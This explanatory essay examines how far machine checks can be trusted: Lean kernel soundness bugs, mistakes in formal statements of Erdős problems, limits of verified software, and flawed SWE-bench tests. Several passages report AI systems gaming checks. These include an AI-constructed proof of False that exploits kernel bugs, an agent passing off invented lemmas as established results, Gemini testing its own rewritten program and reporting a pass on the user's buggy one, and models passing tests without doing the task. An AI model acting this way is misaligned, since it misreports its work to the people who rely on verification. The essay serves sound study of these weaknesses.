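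Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered this bug, because the front end, which translates code for the kernel, catches the malformed expression. Kumar's proof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura calls that misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand. The kernel has to reject bad input no matter where it comes from. De Moura describes the mistake as an "implementation bug", not a flaw in the underlying rules.

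nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated flaw, which was that it failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The false proof had an expression of that kind in exactly the place where the official kernel did not look. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's flaw, and its maintainers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar told de Moura that he thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

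### Other bugs in Lean and Rocq

In March 2026, a search with Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none was weak evidence that Lean had no such bugs, and by the end of July people had found two.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar's publication (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator's users were safe. The Collatz bug was more serious because the malformed definition survived the export that is supposed to separate the proof from its author's code.

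After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to examine the kernel and found more bugs. The release notes for versions 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) and 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026) describe the fixes. The table lists the Collatz bug and four of the bugs found later.

| Fixed in | Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Skipped part of a nested inductive type | Old version accepted the proof because of a separate flaw |
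| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Missed that some types could turn out to be propositions | Caught |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Gave different answers about whether two expressions are equal, depending on earlier comparisons | Caught |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Failed to reject a malformed term when testing for propositions | Accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Let a counter overflow and corrupt memory | Not affected |

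In the equality bug, a harmless-looking shortcut made the kernel unsound. Lean's equality test (step 5 of the earlier example) is allowed to miss some equal expressions. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and chained them together. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal, even where the test alone would have failed. The result of the same comparison could therefore change during a proof, and an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of False.

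Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) say that all three of the faults fixed on 21 August need deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter much more to someone checking a stranger's proof than to a mathematician checking her own. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) similarly distinguished mathematics, "a cooperative activity" in which people deal with mistakes easily enough, from adversarial uses such as programs that carry their own proofs of safety. An AI system whose only goal is to get a proof accepted belongs with the adversarial uses, even if its user is an honest mathematician.

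### Does a second kernel help?

De Moura concludes from the Collatz episode that checking with an independent kernel "still works", because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He adds that users have to keep both programs up to date. The dates support this, since nanoda's maintainers had fixed their bug before Kumar published, and anyone who ran the current version that day should have seen the proof fail.

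This supports a weaker claim than it might seem to. Two kernels that rarely err would almost never both accept a false proof picked at random, but someone who knows a bug in each can try to write a false proof that exploits both bugs, as happened with the Collatz proof.

Different kernels can also have the same bug. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, another alternative to the official kernel, had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro had ported that part from the official version. nanoda is an independent implementation, but it accepted the false proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have caught it. Each alternative had a flaw that the other probably didn't, which is a decent argument for running both. Extra kernels make forgery harder, since a forger has to get one proof past all of them, but running them doesn't measure the false-acceptance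 rate.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took a different view in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 30 July 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda had missed the latest error too. Paulson compared storing proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

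His preferred design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s proof assistant, and doesn't use proof terms. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, theorems in this design are a protected kind of data. A program can create one only by applying a rule of inference to axioms or to theorems it already has. To prove "P implies P", it applies one rule to get "P, assuming P" and another to make the assumption the "if" part of the statement. Each rule checks its step as it runs, so the program doesn't need to keep a record of the proof for later checking.

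Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, including the nested ones behind the Collatz bug, and he says that similar built-in support for recursive functions caused several soundness bugs in Rocq. Set theory and simple type theory need only a few basic principles, from which users can construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel. Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks", but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. He recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and mentions Candle as the ultimate choice. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

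The Collatz bug fits Paulson's argument about size very well, but later evidence weakened his argument against independent checkers. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further programming mistakes Selsam had found by then, and later in August it caught both proofs built on the equality bug. Paulson could answer that people found these bugs by deliberately attacking the official kernel, and that nanoda has yet to expose a false proof that somebody was relying on.

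Proof terms also let the kernel run as a separate program, out of reach of the code that produced the proof, an advantage his post doesn't address. In an LCF-style system, the proof search and the protected theorems share one program, so a hostile author might attack the protection itself. This matters little among colleagues, but it is a serious concern when the author is an AI system that can write arbitrary code.

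### Kernels with proofs of their own

The two sides agree on at least one remedy, proving the kernel correct. Carneiro had started this work with lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that it had already exposed one soundness bug. By July 2026 the work did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have revealed the Collatz bug.

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organization that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proposition False has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it unless the set theory is inconsistent.

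Lean's official kernel checked that theorem, so if the kernel has another bug, the theorem could in principle be wrong. But the proof would have to use that bug, by accident or design, and readers can also check the proof with the other kernels.

The proof also covers only con-leche's source code. The compiler that turns the code into a running program could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler, so the Rust version would probably reject a false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's compiler.

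### Rechecking old proofs

A soundness bug makes a kernel's past acceptance of proofs weaker evidence than people thought, but it does not make those proofs wrong. Anyone can run the saved proofs through the corrected kernel. Those that never relied on the bug should pass again, and Kumar's should fail. Nobody can rerun an expert's opinion this way after finding out that the expert made a mistake. LCF-style systems keep no proof terms, but their users can rerun the files that generated the proofs.

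Lean now has a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. A stricter setting also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, the Rust translation, and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. con-leche can recheck all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The largest AI-written proofs are much harder to recheck. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Compilation succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines. De Moura says the current method of rechecking with outside kernels does not scale to projects of this size. These proofs are also the hardest for people to read, so they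 most need checking by a second kernel.

A recheck also helps only if somebody runs it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena noted that for many of them nobody had yet run all the tests needed to call the results checked in Lean, though there was no reason to expect failures. OpenAI's authors have retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

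Other AI-written proofs depend on the same check. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under an outside force. According to Hales, an AI-written Lean version accompanied the announcement. Xena mentions a more recent Lean proof, by Axiom's AI system, of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Readers who can't follow these arguments have to rely on the kernel or on experts who can.

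By December, Comparator's online version was running six kernel checks on each submission. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately worded a much easier theorem to look like Goldbach's conjecture. All six checks correctly accepted it, because the proof was valid for the statement he had written.

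## Correct proofs of the wrong statement: Erdős problems and verified software

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what its reader thinks it means. A person has to judge that by reading the statement and every definition it relies on. Karazoupis wrote a misleading statement on purpose, but people also write them by accident.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone stating it formally from scratch has to define "prime". A whole number n greater than 1 is prime if no number d strictly between 1 and n divides it. Lean's notation for "d divides n" is `d ∣ n`. Suppose the author swaps the letters and writes `n ∣ d`. Now n counts as prime if it doesn't divide any of the smaller numbers d. No number divides a smaller positive number, so every number above 1 is "prime". The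 conjecture then has a one-line proof, because any even n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2). Lean's kernel would correctly accept this proof. A reader could catch the mistake by checking whether 4 is prime under the definition.

### Nine statements from seven problems

Paul Erdős left many open problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 that he and his collaborators posed. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind, have translated some of them into Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements in the library as of early February 2026.

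The agent starts with a Lean file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the proof, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. A separate program checks that the agent hasn't altered the statement. Some failed attempts relied on invented lemmas that the agent described as established results. Lean doesn't accept a citation in place of a proof, so none of these attempts counted.

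The agent solved nine of the 353 statements, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem. The abstract describes the result as nine Erdős problems, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements come from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those.

| Problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
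|---|---|---|
| 26 | A variant posed by Tenenbaum, which gives a stronger result | Resolved |
| 125 | The question, with "density" read as lower density | Resolved |
| 152 | The question as posed | Resolved |
| 846 | The question as posed | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, with "density" in part (i) read as upper density | Marked solved, but one reading is open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

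Even a count of four is a little generous. The agent first solved Problem 125 with a different meaning of "density", and the team then changed the statement and ran the agent again. For Problem 26, Tsoukalas and colleagues credit a simple counterexample by Ruzsa with resolving Erdős's original question, so the agent solved only the variant. All nine proofs are valid, and the disagreement is only about which statements they prove.

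### Problem 741 and the meaning of "density"

Let A be a set of whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A, including a member added to itself. In part (i) of Problem 741, A + A has positive density, and the question is whether one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density.

The density of a set is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians find it by taking the share of the numbers up to N that are in the set and letting N grow. For the even numbers this share approaches 1/2, and such a limit is called the natural density. For some sets, the share has no limit. For example, 1,111 of the numbers up to 1,999 begin with the digit 1, or about 56 percent, but there are still only 1,111 up to 9,999, or about 11 percent. The share keeps rising and falling like this forever. Mathematicians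 then use the upper density, the highest level that the share keeps approaching (here 5/9), and the lower density, the lowest such level (here 1/9).

Erdős's question therefore has at least three formal versions.

| Reading of "positive density" | What it requires of the share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural density | It approaches a limit above zero | Disproved |
| Upper density | It returns again and again to some fixed level above zero | Proved |
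| Lower density | It eventually stays above some fixed level above zero | Open |

The agent's proof for upper density divides the number line into blocks, each vastly longer than everything before it, and assigns the members of A to A₁ and A₂ in alternate blocks. At the end of a block that belongs to A₁, the members of A₂ all come from earlier blocks and contribute very few sums. If A + A is dense up to that point, A₁ + A₁ must be too. The same holds for A₂ + A₂ at the end of the next block. The blocks keep alternating, so each sumset is dense up to infinitely many points, which is enough for upper density.

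The same split does not work for lower density. During a long A₂ block, A₁ gains no members, so A₁ + A₁ contains no numbers between twice the block's starting point and the block's end. By the end of the block, the share of integers up to that point that are in A₁ + A₁ has fallen almost to zero.

Each of the three versions is a valid reading of "positive density", so choosing between them meant guessing what Erdős had in mind. The agent first disproved the version with natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that version. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the library's page for the problem, still lists the disproof, with a note that it uses "a literal interpretation". Readers would reach opposite answers to Erdős's question depending on whether they saw only that entry or only the later proof.

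If the person who posed a problem is alive, they can clarify which statement they meant. The agent also worked on a problem by Ben Green about whether two families of functions are the same, and solved it for real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The researchers used numerical calculation to find a likely counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it works. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI proof resolved one version of a problem but nobody was sure it was the intended one. A further run produced the formal proof that people now accept as the full solution.

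### Checking the statement

Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős from 68 conjectures stated in Lean. Fifty come from the Formal Conjectures library. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one he thought represented it best. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each was faithful to the original problem. When a problem was too vague to have one formal version, he chose the question that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest one.

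Adamczewski and Bloom write that readers must still trust the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. Readers must also trust Bloom's judgment. He runs the website that collects these problems, so he is about as well qualified as anyone, but he is only one reader, and nobody has measured how often a reviewer like him misses a fault.

The differences can be very small. One conjecture in the benchmark, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. It states how many edges a graph on n points needs to guarantee that it contains every tree (a connected graph without loops) on k + 1 points. The benchmark's list of problems says at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 edges, while the summary of the solution, after renumbering, says more than (k − 1)n/2. With n = 5 and k = 2, that means four edges in the list and three in the summary. The summary's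 argument covers its own, stronger version, so the difference did not affect the result here. But a proof of only the weaker version would have left some cases of the stronger one open.

Conjectures about integer sequences carry less risk. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used Gemini to translate 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. A test like this would catch the faulty definition of "prime", but not a mistake in the conjecture itself. People therefore reviewed the results by hand and found 44 proofs that were correctly stated and new. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on the same 492 conjectures, argues that such statements are fairly safe because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated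 objects rest on long chains of definitions, any of which can be faulty.

Faulty statements also turn up more often among solved problems than among all problems, because a slip can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Suppose people formalize 1,000 hard problems and 30 of the statements contain such a slip. An AI system proves 20 of those 30 and 2 percent of the other 970, which is about 19. Roughly half of its proofs are then of the wrong statement, even though 97 percent of the statements were right and the kernel made no mistakes. If a stronger system proves all 30 and half of the other 970, the share falls to about 6 percent.

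These numbers are invented, but the effect is a reason to reread a statement whenever its proof is surprisingly easy. Tsoukalas and colleagues list detecting faulty statements as one of their agent's uses. In the Erdős run, the team changed the meaning of "density" in two of the nine solved statements, both times after the agent had settled the earlier version.

### What a verified program guarantees

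A proof about software also needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was the labor required. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this work with the verification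 of seL4.

The proofs guarantee less than the word "verified" might suggest. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. The seL4 proofs establish that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger claim. The comparison is therefore good evidence that proofs have become cheaper, but dividing 20 person-years by the cost per library would exaggerate how much.

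### Two faults around lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

This requirement is sensible but incomplete. A program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy it, though lean-zip's proofs also cover the details of the compression format. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, but a user who opens a file from a stranger needs to know what happens with other data.

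*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude then used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to look for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found two faults.

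One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data inside, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. No theorem was false. The agents had proved nothing about the archive reader, so no specification required it to handle a header with a false size.

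The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24, but its arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore allocated only 23, and the program then wrote past the end of them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The runtime is part of lean-zip's trusted base, because a proof about the source code assumes that the runtime executes it correctly.

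Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and the post attributes this to verification. The Lean language is probably part of the reason, because it prevents most such errors by design. The archive reader had no memory errors of its own either, even though no theorems had been proved about it. A 2011 study of CompCert, which the post cites, is better evidence for verification. Testing found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

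### Can people audit the specification?

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who work on verified software themselves, argue that people trust formal proofs of AI-written code too readily. One of their worries is that an assumption can make a theorem useless. For example, someone might prove that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behavior, assuming the program eventually stops. That theorem would not help a user whose program might run forever.

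They also worry about AI systems that verify a different program from the one the user supplied. They once gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked for a test that would run it on many generated inputs. Gemini rewrote the sorting program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported that the test had passed. The report was true of Gemini's version but gave the user no information about the buggy one. A formal proof can have the same problem whenever an AI system first translates the user's code into the proof assistant's language. One partial remedy is to run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results, as von Hippel and colleagues did for a networking protocol.

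A third difficulty is deciding how much of the machine the specification should describe. A proof about C code usually assumes that the compiler and the chip behave as expected. But on some memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in the rows next to it, which a normal model of memory doesn't allow for. A specification could describe the hardware in more detail, but then someone would have to check a much longer specification.

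A statement is still far shorter than its proof, and easier to audit. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The lean-zip theorem is about five lines long. The reader can also write the statement herself, as Comparator's users do, so the AI system doesn't choose the wording.

This reply is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem. It is less convincing when a short statement depends on hundreds of definitions, because the reader has to check those too. For software, she also has to notice what hasn't been proved. A careful reader would have found nothing wrong with the lean-zip theorem. To anticipate the crash, she would have had to ask which parts of the program had no theorems and what an untrusted file could do to them.

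## Code that passes its tests: SWE-bench Verified

Most AI-written code comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows that the program is correct on that input, for example that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. (Rerunning research code to check a published number is also a test with a single input.) People who rely on a program usually want to know whether it also works on inputs that nobody has tried.

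### What a passed test suite shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction d of its users' inputs. A tester draws n inputs independently at random from the same population and hides them from the program's author. Each test has a 1 − d chance of missing the fault, so the program passes all n tests with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 1 percent, the program has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests and a 0.7 percent chance of passing 500.

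Rarer faults are much harder to catch. With d at 0.1 percent, the program passes 500 tests 61 percent of the time. Freivalds's test for matrix products catches any wrong product, however small the error, with probability at least one half on each random test, but a program can be wrong on only one input in a billion. Random tests can therefore show that a program rarely fails, but not that it never does. How often it fails also depends on who supplies the inputs. The file that crashed lean-zip would almost never turn up in ordinary use, but an attacker could send it every time.

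The formula only applies if the author finishes the program without knowing which inputs the tester will draw. If she knows them, she could write a program that stores the n expected answers and returns nonsense for every other input. Then d is close to 1, but the program still passes every time. An honest author who keeps editing her code until a known suite passes has a milder version of this problem, because she has fitted the code to those inputs.

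Developers pick the inputs in real test suites by hand rather than at random, which can catch rare cases that random sampling would miss. But they tend to leave out cases they didn't think of, and 100 tests of the same few lines of code may provide little more evidence than one.

### How the benchmark grades a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or a request for a feature, that the project's developers have since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading:

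1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. It edits the code.
3. The grader runs tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after that fix, to catch damage to the rest of the project.
5. The change counts as correct only if every test passes.

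In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 whose descriptions seemed clear and whose tests seemed fair. This subset is called SWE-bench Verified, where "Verified" refers to the human review of the tasks, not to any proof about the code. AI companies came to report their scores on it in most major model releases, and by February 2026 the highest score was 80.9 percent.

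Developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often their own, not to judge other solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the tests, describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a correct change. Some tests don't run all the code that the change affects, and others run it but accept a result that is only superficially right. OpenAI's audit, described below, later showed that passing isn't always necessary, since a correct change can fail.

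### How many passing changes are wrong?

Estimates of how often incorrect changes pass the tests vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which 7.8 percent of the changes that passed were incorrect, and a manual review of 251 changes by an agent built on GPT-4 in which 12.75 percent were incorrect but passed.

Researchers have found more errors by adding tests. SWE-ABS uses AI to write plausible but wrong changes that pass the existing tests, and then writes new tests to catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed the existing ones, or about 20 percent. Some of the rejected submissions may have been correct, because a new test can demand behavior specific to the developers' own fix. The SWE-ABS team had already found such tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and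 revised or removed them.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, looked for errors in code changes that had passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 425 of the 500 tasks, or 85.0 percent. For each passing change, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the developers' fix would pass and Claude's would fail. It succeeded for 134 of them, nearly a third, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2 percent.

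Nearly a third probably overestimates the share of wrong fixes, since two programs can behave differently and both satisfy the issue. On the other hand, the auditor may have missed some faults. A proof would cover every input, but Ma and colleagues found that the AI's specifications often left out part of what the issue required.

The rising numbers across these studies suggest that people find more faults when they look harder. They don't show that models have got worse, because the studies used different AI systems and different definitions of an error. None of the studies gives an upper bound on the false-acceptance rate for a sender that is trying to get a bad change through. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in which models satisfied tests without doing the task.

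### What the maintainers would have accepted

Projects like these have maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked some of them to judge changes that had already passed the tests. It published the results in March 2026 as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change.)

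Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes without telling the reviewers which were which. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier.

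METR used that figure, the acceptance rate for human work, as its baseline. If the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, half the human rate, METR scored the model at 50 percent. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

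The baseline could be too high, because a reviewer might have recognized a human change that was already part of the project and accepted it for that reason. That would make the AI changes look worse by comparison. The gap also ranged from 18 points for the library scikit-learn to 43 points for the testing tool pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap could come from either a strict reviewer or a weak test suite.

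For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- **Code quality:** the change was badly written or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** it broke other code in the project.
- **Core function:** it didn't properly fix the issue, or it contained bugs.

If the claim is "this change fixes the issue and breaks nothing", only the last two kinds of rejection are evidence that the tests accepted a false claim. A change rejected for style may still work correctly. The share of changes that maintainers rejected is therefore not the tests' false-acceptance rate for that claim. It is closer to the rate for "this change is ready to merge", which the tests never checked.

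The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many issues that had previously failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Claude models.

The maintainers had no automated checks to run, so they may have missed bugs and counted too few functional failures. But the comparison also disadvantaged the models, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR says better prompting might fix many of the quality problems.

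### Tests that reject correct changes

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were causing the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one.

They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
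|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Too wide: the tests check for things the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One overly narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asked for pylint's diagrams to show type information. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue description never mentions it. A model that solved the problem without using that name would fail before any tests ran.

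One task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI saw models fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

### Solutions that models remembered

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new `edit_only` option in the web framework Django, although the task description didn't clearly call for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added such an option around version 4.1.

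To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the developers' fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The grader hid the tests from the models, but the fixes had been public for years and were in the training data. This violated the sampling formula's assumption that the code's author knows nothing about the tests.

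If a model remembers the right fix for a Django bug, passing the tests is still just as good evidence that the bug is fixed. But it is much weaker evidence that the model can fix a bug it has never seen, which is what people use benchmark scores to predict. If a test requires a name that the bug description doesn't give, passing may even suggest that the model remembered the fix, since a model working only from the description would have had to guess the name.

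OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks contained errors.

### One in 27 or 59 percent?

METR had also checked for wrongful rejections and found hardly any. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one issue, or 3.7 percent, compared with OpenAI's 59.4 percent.

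OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would merge. METR's figure would therefore leave out a change that failed a bad test if the change was also wrong, or if it worked but was too untidy to merge.

The choice of problems matters even more. OpenAI looked only at problems that a fairly strong model kept failing, and unfair tests would be more common among those. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the 82 flawed tasks would be about 16 percent of the benchmark. METR's sample was small and not random, and it came from three of the 12 projects. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19 percent.

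Unfair tests also account for a larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak model's. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, and that neither of two models has memorized any solutions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks it solves correctly | 50% | 95% |
| Failures on the 420 fair tasks | 210 | 21 |
| Failures on the 80 unfair tasks | 80 | 80 |
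| Correct solutions among the unfair failures | 40 | 76 |
| Share of all failures that are wrongful | 14% | 75% |

The tests are the same in both columns. When most changes were bad, a failed test usually meant a bad change, and METR's assumption that changes failing the tests would also fail review was reasonable for the models it studied. When a model solves nearly everything, a failure is more likely to reflect a flaw in the test.

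### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has larger tasks in several programming languages. Its public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects. People wrote out the requirements for each task, which should have prevented surprises like `get_annotation`. Within eight months the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Most of the faults were familiar, including tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. The engineers judged that in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem was tests that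 checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The pipeline put this share at 4.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about one person's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired the benchmark. They defined a task as valid if its tests pass every solution that satisfies the instructions and fail every other solution, so the tests must be both complete and sound. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

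| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct solutions |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct solutions |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct solutions |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete solutions |
| Instructions give away the answer | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
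| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

(The 480 is not a count of tasks that gave wrong verdicts. Many of the repairs to grading programs only narrowed down which tests the program ran.)

One removed task shows how little a test can check. The task was to write a cache, which stores data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stored nothing and never found anything would have passed.

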